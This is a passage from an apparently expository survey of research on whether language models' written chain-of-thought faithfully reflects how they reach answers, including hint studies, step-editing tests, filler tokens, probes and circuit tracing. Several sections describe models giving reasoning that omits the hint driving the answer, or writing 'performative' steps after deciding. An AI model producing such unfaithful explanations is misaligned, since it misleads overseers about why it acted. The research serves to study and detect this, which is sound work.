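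Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that texts without the hint are often merely incomplete. This is weak evidence, because repeated attempts raise the chance of almost anything. If a model mentioned the hint in just 13 per cent of its texts, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

They reply that random mentions would make the curves rise for every kind of hint. But if mentions of the black squares are extremely rare, the curve for that hint will look flat too. And someone who reads only one text learns nothing from the 15 that the model might have written.

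Their other experiment is more convincing. It separates the effect that a hint has directly from the effect that it has through the text. Let *x* be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and *c* and $c_h$ the texts the model writes in each case. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are the averages, over many questions, of

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

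$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

Suppose a professor's hint points to Ben in the age puzzle. With no hint and the ordinary text, the model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.05. Adding the hint but keeping the ordinary text raises this to 0.15, so the direct effect is 0.10. If the researchers remove the hint but insert the text the model wrote when it had the hint, the probability is 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.40. Most of the hint's influence would pass through the text, even if the text never mentions a professor.

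With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. For Llama-3-8B, it was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets. The direct effect was usually larger for hints in the metadata, which state the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the texts it wrote with the metadata hint instead made the hinted answer less likely.

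So a text that doesn't mention a hint may still help produce the answer. Part of the indirect effect may be trivial, though, because models sometimes state their answer within the reasoning, and inserting a text that contains "so it's Ben" will make "Ben" more likely. Even a large indirect effect wouldn't make the text a good explanation. Someone could read an argument for Ben that the model did use and still not know that the model wrote it because of a professor.

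### Editing the written steps

The most direct way to test whether the written steps affect the answer is to change them. Lanham and colleagues did this in four ways with a 175-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. It was not a reasoning model in the current sense, and its written steps averaged only four sentences in total.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut the text off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences didn't change it. In the error test, they had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. One question was about the Huhulians, 30 per cent of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24 per cent have at least four. The right answer is 24 per cent of 30 per cent, or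 7.2 per cent. With 24 changed to 20, the original model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The error clearly changed the answer, although 7.2 is slightly closer to 6 than 4.67 is.

Each test has a summary score, which is 0 if the edits never change the answer and rises as the answer depends on more of the text. The table shows the results for five of the eight sets.

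| Questions | Truncation score | Error score | Accuracy without text (%) | Accuracy with text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The written steps changed the answer on more than 60 per cent of the algebra questions, but on fewer than 10 per cent of those in three science sets. Steps can also affect the answer without making it more accurate. On the logic questions, the answer depended quite heavily on the steps, yet accuracy was almost the same without them.

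The remaining edits tested whether something other than the content of the steps caused the gains. When another model paraphrased the beginning of the text without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against hidden information in the choice of words. Replacing the text with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no text at all, which matches what Wei and colleagues had found a year earlier.

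An answer that changes after an edit is good evidence that the model used the text, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. In the error test, the model may have corrected the mistake in a later sentence, which would require using the text. Or it may be able to reach the same answer without the text. Lanham and colleagues point out that they had no independent way of knowing how the model reached its answers, so they could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm that a text was faithful.

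### The advantage of a step

Editing puts words into the text that the model might never have written. Du and colleagues avoid this by leaving the text alone and asking how much each step changed the chance of the final answer. They borrow the measure from reinforcement learning. The state *s* is the question together with all the steps so far, and *a* is the next step. *V*(*s*) is the probability that the model will end up with a given answer if it continues from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same probability once it has written *a*. The advantage of the step is the difference:

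$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

If the given answer is the correct one, the advantage measures how much a step helps. To study faithfulness, Du and colleagues use the answer from the model's original response, whether or not it is correct.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so Du and colleagues estimate them by resampling. In the age puzzle, they would stop the text just before "Ann is also older than Cara", have the model finish it 50 times and count how often it answers "Ann". Then they would do the same from just after that sentence. If the counts were 30 and 48, the estimates would be *V* = 0.60 and *Q* = 0.96, and the step's advantage would be 0.36.

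The geometry problem had two similar-looking self-checks. The one about point A raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent, an advantage of 0.42. The one about the problem setup had an advantage of about zero.

With fifty samples, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for probabilities near 50 per cent, so a small difference between neighbouring steps may be noise. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting jumps across the whole response. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the responses of their main model, Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only about 2 per cent of steps met this standard.

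The study then tested whether other models could identify the consequential steps by reading the text. Each judge ranked the steps by importance and scored higher the nearer the top it placed the consequential ones. Random ranking would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would be expected to score only about 0.6, because the labels come from noisy samples. The best of four general-purpose models scored about a ninth of that expected maximum. After training on the task, judges reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, but only 0.07 to 0.10 on those with right answers. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps that the better trained judges ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in wrong responses, and 8 to 16 per cent in right ones.

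Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one where the model states its answer, which is easy to spot. Otherwise, the text seems to contain little information about which steps mattered, at least in small models' responses to mathematical problems.

A step with no advantage may still be necessary, because advantage measures only how much the step changed the model's chance of success. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Working out one part of the expression has zero advantage, since the model was already certain to do that and to get the right answer. But if it had written something different at that point, it might have got the wrong answer.

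This matters for two of their findings. In one experiment, they asked Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, to judge who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. Without a cue, 58 per cent of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the model almost always agreed with it, and only 15 per cent of responses contained such a step. The cue made the verdict predictable from the start, but the model may still have reached it through the text it wrote.

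They also found that thinking mode raised the proportion of responses that were likely to end in the right answer from the first step onwards, from 24 to 61 per cent. *V* is the chance of success for a model that goes on to write the rest of its reasoning, so a model that needs ten written steps and always gets them right has a *V* of 1 before it writes any of them. Their conclusion that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins" therefore goes too far.

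### Answers that come early

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after every sentence of their reasoning to test whether they already had an answer. They closed the reasoning section, supplied the opening words of an answer and recorded how the model completed it. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

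The averages obscure a difference between tasks: the model generally decided early when choosing tools, but not when doing mathematics. When it had to choose a tool from a list, it kept its initial choice in almost 98 per cent of cases. On multiple-choice questions, its answer never changed in about 59 per cent of cases. On mathematical problems with numerical answers, its answer changed at least once in about 80 per cent. Removing all the reasoning reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the mathematical problems.

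"Explain later" isn't quite right either. Nobody can know which change of answer is the last until the response is over, and some of the 760 tokens may be checks that could have changed the answer but happened to confirm it. Someone who adds up a bill a second time and gets the same total is checking the first sum rather than explaining it. Still, much of this text seems dispensable. Predicting when the answer had settled could save about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B while lowering accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

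Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared such forced answers with what a reader could learn from the text. At each point in a response, they forced an answer and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether the text so far indicated an answer. The responses came from two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

On MMLU, where many questions mainly test recall, forced answers usually matched the final answer from the beginning, while the reader could identify it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, which is near zero when the reader improves about as fast as the forced answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for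 GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.334 and 0.185. A version of the test that used hidden states gave similar results.

They call the text "performative" when a model continues to write out reasoning without revealing that it is already confident in an answer. They attribute this to training rather than to the pretence the word suggests. Training rewards right answers but does little to reward a model for being brief or for stating its conclusion as soon as it has one. If a model discusses four options at length after it has in effect picked one, that may just be a habit that training didn't penalise.

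### Dots and irrelevant traces

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found tasks on which written steps still help when their content is replaced with something meaningless, which suggests that the content isn't what helps on those tasks. In one task, the model has to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. Given 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 00.

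A written solution would list the sum of every pair and look for a third item that brings the total to zero. For example, if digits are added without carrying, 73 and 27 make 90, and adding 10 makes 00. A small transformer couldn't reliably solve the longer problems when it had to answer immediately, but it solved all of them when a row of dots came before the answer. On another task, the model had to count matching pairs after reversing a transformation of the input, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy with meaningless tokens.

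The dots help because the network computes a hidden state at each of them. One dot's hidden state can hold the sum of one pair, the next layer can check whether any third item completes it, and the final token can collect the results. None of this appears in the text. But the models learned to use the dots this way only with special training, which included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. They didn't learn it from solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most ordinary reasoning.

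Lanham and colleagues found that commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from filler dots, but some later models do benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent when it had to add two remembered facts. On the same task, counting from 1 to 50 raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent. DeepSeek V3 also improved from 61 to 70 per cent on questions about the position of a letter. The filler had to come after the question, as expected if the model uses the extra tokens to work on it. The prompts also contained five examples with filler, which gave the models some indication of how to treat it.

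In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested text that, unlike dots, has a meaning, but the wrong one. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some of the training examples contained a record of A*, a standard search algorithm, solving the maze. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the smallest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Every line of the record has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether the records a model writes are valid.

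Models trained on correct records often found a correct path after writing an invalid record. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each described a search of a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without making the records more valid.

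So valid steps aren't always necessary for a right answer, even when a model has learned to write steps first. It is less clear how far this extends, because the models had half a billion parameters and were trained only on mazes. A model trained on billions of ordinary sentences may be much more likely to use words in their ordinary sense. In Lanham and colleagues' error test, changing one number in the written steps for an algebra problem often did change the model's answer.

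### Text as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, suggest a way to think about text that affects the answer without reliably explaining it. They distinguish reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same sequence when a person reads it as English. Each forward pass starts afresh, so whatever the model needs from its earlier work has to be recoverable from the tokens. On this view, the tokens are the state of a computation, stored between passes. Their function is to let the computation continue, and a reader can't assume that they record how it went.

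Written notes can help someone reach an answer without describing how they worked it out. Someone adding a column of numbers might write "carry 3" or make three marks in the margin. They can use either note to finish the sum, but neither describes how they added the digits. If someone else changes the 3 to a 4, the total will probably be wrong.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides some support for this. Performance hardly changed when researchers removed every token that wasn't a number or a symbol, so the models needed the intermediate results but not the sentences around them. The researchers also replaced each number with a single special token, which worked better than ordinary steps for multiplying five-digit numbers but worse on another kind of problem, where the numbers to be stored were larger.

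A row of identical dots fits this account less well, since it stores only its own length. The dots give the network room for more computation, but they don't preserve a result as a written "90" does. The accuracy of the paths doesn't show whether the models used the swapped maze records as a private code, which the view of Levy and colleagues would allow, or as filler.

### When does a model need the text?

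How much the written steps matter depends on the problem and the model. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight sets of questions, writing out steps changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little from writing steps, apparently because they couldn't use them well. In a separate test with sums of 2 to 16 numbers, the steps mattered more for longer sums and less for larger models.

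Later work fits this pattern. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer was harder to detect early in the reasoning of smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in almost all responses to AIME problems, but less often in responses to the school-level problems of GSM8K. A result about faithfulness on one benchmark can therefore go out of date, because a better model may no longer need the written steps to answer the same questions.

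Some problems probably require words however capable the model is, because a single forward pass allows only a limited number of consecutive steps. Pfau and colleagues show that even with many dots, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, because dots add parallel computation rather than consecutive steps. A large model can presumably find the oldest of three people without dots or words, but it probably needs words to compare two people far apart in a shuffled age puzzle that can be arbitrarily long.

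## What happens inside the model when it draws an inference?

If a model answers the three-person age puzzle without writing any steps, any inference it makes takes place in its hidden states. Probes can show that hidden states contain a piece of information, interventions can show that the model uses it, and circuit tracing tries to map the path from the question to the answer.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

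A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. Someone could collect the hidden states from thousands of age puzzles and look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

close to 1 when the first person named is older than the third, and close to 0 otherwise. Here *h* is the hidden state. If the probe also works on new puzzles, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, would treat this as evidence that the hidden states encode the information.

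A probe's success doesn't establish a mechanism. The probe may have picked up on something else, such as the order of the names, if the first person named is the oldest in most of the training puzzles. Testing it on puzzles that break this pattern would expose the problem. Even if the probe has found the right information, the model may not use it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a clear case of this in Anthropic's Claude models. They read hidden states with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses the average

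$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This measures how much a small change in one token's hidden state at that layer changes the final hidden states of that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish with various tasks. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in every task. They then replaced the "Spanish" part of the hidden states with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The intervention showed that the representation read by the lens affected one answer and not the other, which the lens readings alone had not shown.

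Activation patching is a common type of intervention. Suppose the "clean" prompt is the original puzzle, with the answer "Ann", and the "corrupted" prompt is "Cara is older than Ben. Ben is older than Ann", with the answer "Cara". Researchers run both, copy one part of the hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted run, and let the model finish. If Δ is the model's score for "Ann" minus its score for "Cara", the part's sufficiency is

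$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If Δ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the sufficiency is 6/8, or 0.75, so patching this part restores most of the original preference for Ann. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary. A part can be sufficient without being necessary, because other parts may carry the same information.

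Patching tests one part of a model at a time. To look for how the parts connect, researchers use circuit tracing. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supports a particular computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They considered neurons hard to interpret because a single neuron often seems to perform several unrelated functions. They therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, many of which represent recognisable concepts.

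For each prompt, they drew a graph of the active features, with arrows showing the influence of one feature on another. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which uses the same technique, calculates each arrow's weight from the first feature's activity and its linear effect on the second.

These graphs leave a lot out. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

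### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned from similar sentences in training to follow "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

The graph contained a two-step path. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together, these led to "Austin". The graph also contained evidence of a shortcut.

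Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

The most informative test replaced the middle step. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, so the model must have been able to use a representation of the state to find its capital.

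This is good evidence of a two-step inference from facts the model had learned in training. It doesn't show how much the two-step path and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer. Some replacements had to be applied more strongly than others, especially when the substitute wasn't a US state, which suggests the mechanism doesn't work the same way for all places.

Later work tested more prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features automatically, and it found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Changing the answer by altering the middle step is stronger evidence than finding a group for it. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale, giving newer Claude models 50 prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced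 "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The representation of "ant" might already have contained some "6", so swapping it in could have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. The animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than the answer swap, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

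They also looked at a calculation with two intermediate results, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at an earlier layer than 42 did, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. They confirmed by patching that these layers mattered in this order.

The lens works directly only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and it gives little useful information in the early layers. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* also found that it did worse than an older method, the logit lens, at every layer of GPT-2 small. That is a reason not to assume its readings are reliable on every model, but it doesn't undermine the evidence from the swaps, which changed the answers of much larger models in ways the researchers had predicted.

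### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, although it described the school method of carrying the 1. In the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which led to "the sum is near 92". The other path used the last digits, 6 and 9, and gave a sum ending in 5. If "near" means within five, only 95 fits both results. The researchers found the same features when they traced the model's answer in the conversation where it explained its method, so it hadn't switched to the school method there.

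The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, but the model also uses it outside ordinary sums. In one text, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature was active, apparently because the model was adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The mechanism is therefore more general than a stored answer to "36 + 59", even though it isn't the method people learn at school.

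### Mechanisms that look like rules

Brinkmann and colleagues found a mechanism much closer to a textbook algorithm in a tiny transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on trees, branching diagrams in which each point (or node) except the root has exactly one parent. The transformer received a shuffled list of connections, such as "A–B" for a parent A and its child B, along with the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and had to write the path from root to goal. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

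To choose the first step, the network has to work out which branch leads to the goal. It does so by working backwards:

1. The first layer copies each parent's name to the position of its child, so that the hidden state for B now contains "A–B".
2. It also copies the goal to the last position in the text.
3. Each later layer finds the connection that leads to the current node and replaces that node with its parent.

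Attention heads, which move information between tokens, perform step 3. Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads. In a six-layer model, these heads can climb five levels in one forward pass, much like the search that solves the age puzzle by moving from Cara to Ben to Ann.

The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of patching. If a head does nothing but supply the node three levels above the goal, its output on one tree should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that position. When they swapped these outputs, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

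For longer paths, the network works upward from several nodes at once, stores the partial paths at otherwise unimportant tokens, and joins those that overlap. If this isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that raises the probability of nodes with children, since a node without children can't lead to a distant goal. So even this small network combines a general rule with a heuristic. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that their findings don't show that transformers can reason in general, or that large models use similar mechanisms.

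Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar mechanism in Llama3-70B, which learned from ordinary text. The model had to infer an abstract rule from examples. For instance, it might see "cat dog cat" and "sun map sun", then have to complete "pen cup". Heads in the early layers replace the words with abstract variables according to how they relate to one another, giving A B A. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable, which is A. Heads in the later layers then retrieve the word A stands for, "pen". A model with such a mechanism can apply a pattern to words it has never seen together.

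In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters apply explicit logical rules without writing out steps. A typical prompt stated that A is true and B is false, defined C as "not A or not B", and asked whether C is true. Removing the facts from the hidden states mattered most in the early layers, removing the formula in the middle layers, and removing the question in the late layers. The order stayed the same when the prompt gave the formula before the facts, so it doesn't just reflect the order of the prompt.

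This shows when the model uses each piece of information, but not what operation it performs. A network that stored the truth value of every short formula might go through the same stages. Chen and colleagues also analysed only problems that a model got right in both the clean and the corrupted version. For Llama and Mistral, these were fewer than half of the problems.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, examined five models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, while they were writing out a deduction. The problems supplied facts and rules labelled with letters. In each step, the models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. For each decision, patching about 3 per cent of the attention heads restored most of the model's original preference, and nearly all of it for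 choosing premises and rules.

The researchers then switched off the most important heads for all three decisions, again about 3 per cent of the total. On the researchers' own problems, the proportion of correct steps fell almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random heads did much less damage. On two established sets of logic problems, the performance of the model phi-4 fell to about chance. It still wrote in the right format, with premises and rules in their usual places, but the steps no longer made sense. So in these models, producing text that looks like a deduction depends partly on different components from choosing the right premises and rules.

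Switching off the heads also lowered scores on general-knowledge questions, though by less, so the heads aren't exclusively for logic. Setting a head's output to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, which may have caused part of the drop in scores.

### Can a collection of heuristics draw an inference?

Other mechanisms don't resemble a single rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron it describes responds to results between 4 and 6, and its strongest effects are on number tokens such as "5", "05" and "005". Such a neuron can only nudge the model towards some answers, but many of them together might pick out the right one. If neuron *i* has activity $a_i$ and adds $a_i w_i(v)$ to the score of answer *v*, their combined contribution is

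$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i(v)$$

Suppose a network scores possible answers to 36 + 59. One neuron adds 2 points to every number from 90 to 99, another adds 2 points to every number ending in 5, and a third adds 1 point to every number from 80 to 95. Then 95 scores 5 and no other number scores more than 3, so the network gives the right answer even though no single neuron computes the sum.

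Combining rough clues can be a way of reasoning. Someone multiplying 19 by 21 might notice that the answer is slightly less than 400 and must end in 9, and conclude that it is 399. These clues depend on the numbers in the question and together support the answer. A model that answers every age puzzle with the first name mentioned follows a simpler and more uniform rule, but it isn't reasoning from the premises, because it would give the same name even if the premises about age changed.

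By this test, the two paths for 36 + 59 plausibly count as an inference. One gives a sum near 92 and the other a last digit of 5. Both results depend on the numbers being added, and together they leave only 95. The case would be much weaker for neurons that each respond to particular memorised sums. Researchers can distinguish these mechanisms by testing unfamiliar cases and by changing one piece of information inside the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the last digit of the year.

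Stricter definitions give a different result. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require rules that refer only to the form of a representation and to logical words, so a rule about numbers near 36 doesn't qualify. Lawrence and Maasch allow any rule, but a model that adds by estimating and matching last digits doesn't exactly apply the rule of carrying, even if it always gets the right sum. In terms of Marr's levels, it performs the same task with a different algorithm.

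Whether a model uses heuristics or a general rule doesn't settle how reliable it is. A collection of heuristics will probably fail on inputs that none of them covers well, and such failures can be hard to predict. But a general rule can also be limited to certain inputs. Brinkmann and colleagues' network has a clean rule for paths of five steps, but on longer paths it has to join partial paths or guess.

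### Removing the concepts that text and answer share

Researchers can ask whether a model's hidden states contain the same concepts when it writes out its reasoning as when it answers directly. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Qianli Wang, Yilong Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They considered only questions where a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning.

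For each question, they took the hidden state at the point where the model gives its answer, once without written reasoning and once after it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, turned both hidden states into lists of active concepts. The researchers then subtracted the concepts on both lists from the hidden state of the direct answer. If *r* is the original state, *r′* the state after the subtraction and $\hat{y}$ the answer, the effect is

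$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

If removing the shared concepts lowers the probability of the answer from 0.80 to 0.30, Δ*p* is 0.50.

Removing the shared concepts had almost as large an effect as removing the same number of the most active concepts. Removing random concepts that weren't shared had almost none, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. But the amount of overlap between the two lists barely predicted the size of the effect. A question with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if overlap and effect were unrelated. Two hidden states can therefore share many concepts that contribute little to the answer.

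The effect also varied by layer, usually peaking in the middle to late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Some concepts with a large effect never appeared in the written reasoning.

A large Δ*p* shows that the model's direct answer depends on concepts that are also present after written reasoning. Qianli Wang and colleagues treat it as evidence of faithfulness, but they removed the concepts from a run in which the model had written nothing, so it doesn't show that the written steps produced the answer. A model that reached "Ann" before writing anything could use the same concept to answer directly and to write its argument. Removing the concept could then have a large effect on the answer even if the text had none.

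Hidden states can also help to detect unfaithful text when nobody knows the mechanism. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Yujing Wang, Yulan He and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to follow how hidden states changed from layer to layer and over the course of a response. They trained a classifier on these patterns, using responses already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 75 per cent on Qwen3 and 74 per cent on Llama 3.1, compared with about 66 and 64 per cent for the best alternatives and 50 per cent for chance. Like other probes, the classifier can identify patterns that accompany unfaithful text without showing that they cause it.

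### Models that reason without text

Some models are designed to carry out their intermediate steps in hidden states. Coconut, a 2024 method, feeds a hidden state back into the model as its next input. CODI trains a model to match its hidden states to those of a model that writes out its steps. Neither method produces readable text for these steps, so researchers have to use interventions to find out what each step does.

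Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, trained or obtained versions of both, based on three small language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each version took six hidden steps before answering. The researchers replaced one step at a time with zeros and counted how often the answer changed. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, removing a step changed 10 to 20 per cent of answers or more for several models. On the common-sense questions of CommonsenseQA, it mostly changed fewer than 10 per cent. In several models, the middle steps mattered most, so the six steps aren't just interchangeable extra computation.

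They also stopped the models early and read out an answer after each step. On the common-sense questions, most of the right answers the models ever reached had appeared within the first few steps. On GSM8K, the number of solved questions kept rising, in some models up to the sixth step. A question counted as solved once the right answer had appeared at any step, so this number could not fall even if a later step gave a wrong answer.

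Li and colleagues changed one step and measured how much this affected the answer they could read out at each later step. In models that wrote out their reasoning, each step mainly affected the next one. In Coconut and CODI, the influence often skipped several steps, and in Coconut it often went from an early step directly to the last. A hidden step therefore need not correspond to one line of a proof. A preference for an answer could also appear in the output before it had stabilized in the hidden states, so it is risky to treat an early readout as a finished conclusion.

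### Hidden states, text or added computation?

Written reasoning adds text, changes the model's hidden states and gives it more computation, all at the same time. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) distinguishes three hypotheses about which of these mainly accounts for a model's reasoning.

If reasoning takes place mainly in hidden states, changing the relevant hidden state should change the answer even when the written steps are incomplete or absent, and the model should often reach intermediate conclusions before writing them. If it takes place mainly in the text, changing the content of a written step should have the largest effect, and the answer should develop as the model writes. If added computation is what matters, other ways of using the same amount of computation should work about as well, regardless of the text's content.

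Each hypothesis has some support. The text hypothesis is strongest when the answer has to depend on the text, for example when a separate program carries out the steps the model has written. Results with filler tokens support the computation hypothesis, and so do methods that improve accuracy by generating many attempts or searching through alternatives. Coconut supports the hidden-state hypothesis, as do experiments in which strengthening a few internal features improved accuracy without any written reasoning.

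Wang finds the hidden-state hypothesis the most convincing. The text hypothesis doesn't easily explain why written reasoning is so often unfaithful. The computation hypothesis doesn't explain why particular hidden states matter so much, and it risks becoming empty if its supporters can attribute every improvement to more computation.

Most existing experiments can't separate the hypotheses because they change two or three things at once. Wang proposes six conditions that would separate them. The table shows each condition applied to a long, shuffled age puzzle that a model often gets wrong.

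| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The model tries the puzzle as usual |
| Relevant change to the text | Researchers insert a useful step, "Ann is older than Cara" |
| Control for the text | They insert an equally long sentence that has no bearing on the answer |
| Relevant change to hidden states | They strengthen the internal representation of Ann as older than Cara |
| Control for hidden states | They make an equally large change in a random direction |
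| Added computation only | They give the model more tokens or attempts, with no other help |

If the useful sentence helps much more than the irrelevant one, this favours the text hypothesis. If the targeted change to hidden states helps much more than the random one, this favours the hidden-state hypothesis. If extra tokens or attempts produce most of the improvement, added computation is the better explanation. Researchers should also measure when the model's answer stops changing.

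Inserting a sentence inevitably also changes the hidden states of later tokens, so the first comparison isn't decisive by itself. Wang therefore adds a more direct test, which either corrupts the text and preserves the important hidden states or does the reverse, and compares the damage. On a revised version of GSM8K, preserving the hidden states was better by 4.9 points. HotpotQA questions require information from several documents, which the model had to retrieve by following a written plan. On that benchmark, preserving the text was better by 1.9 points.

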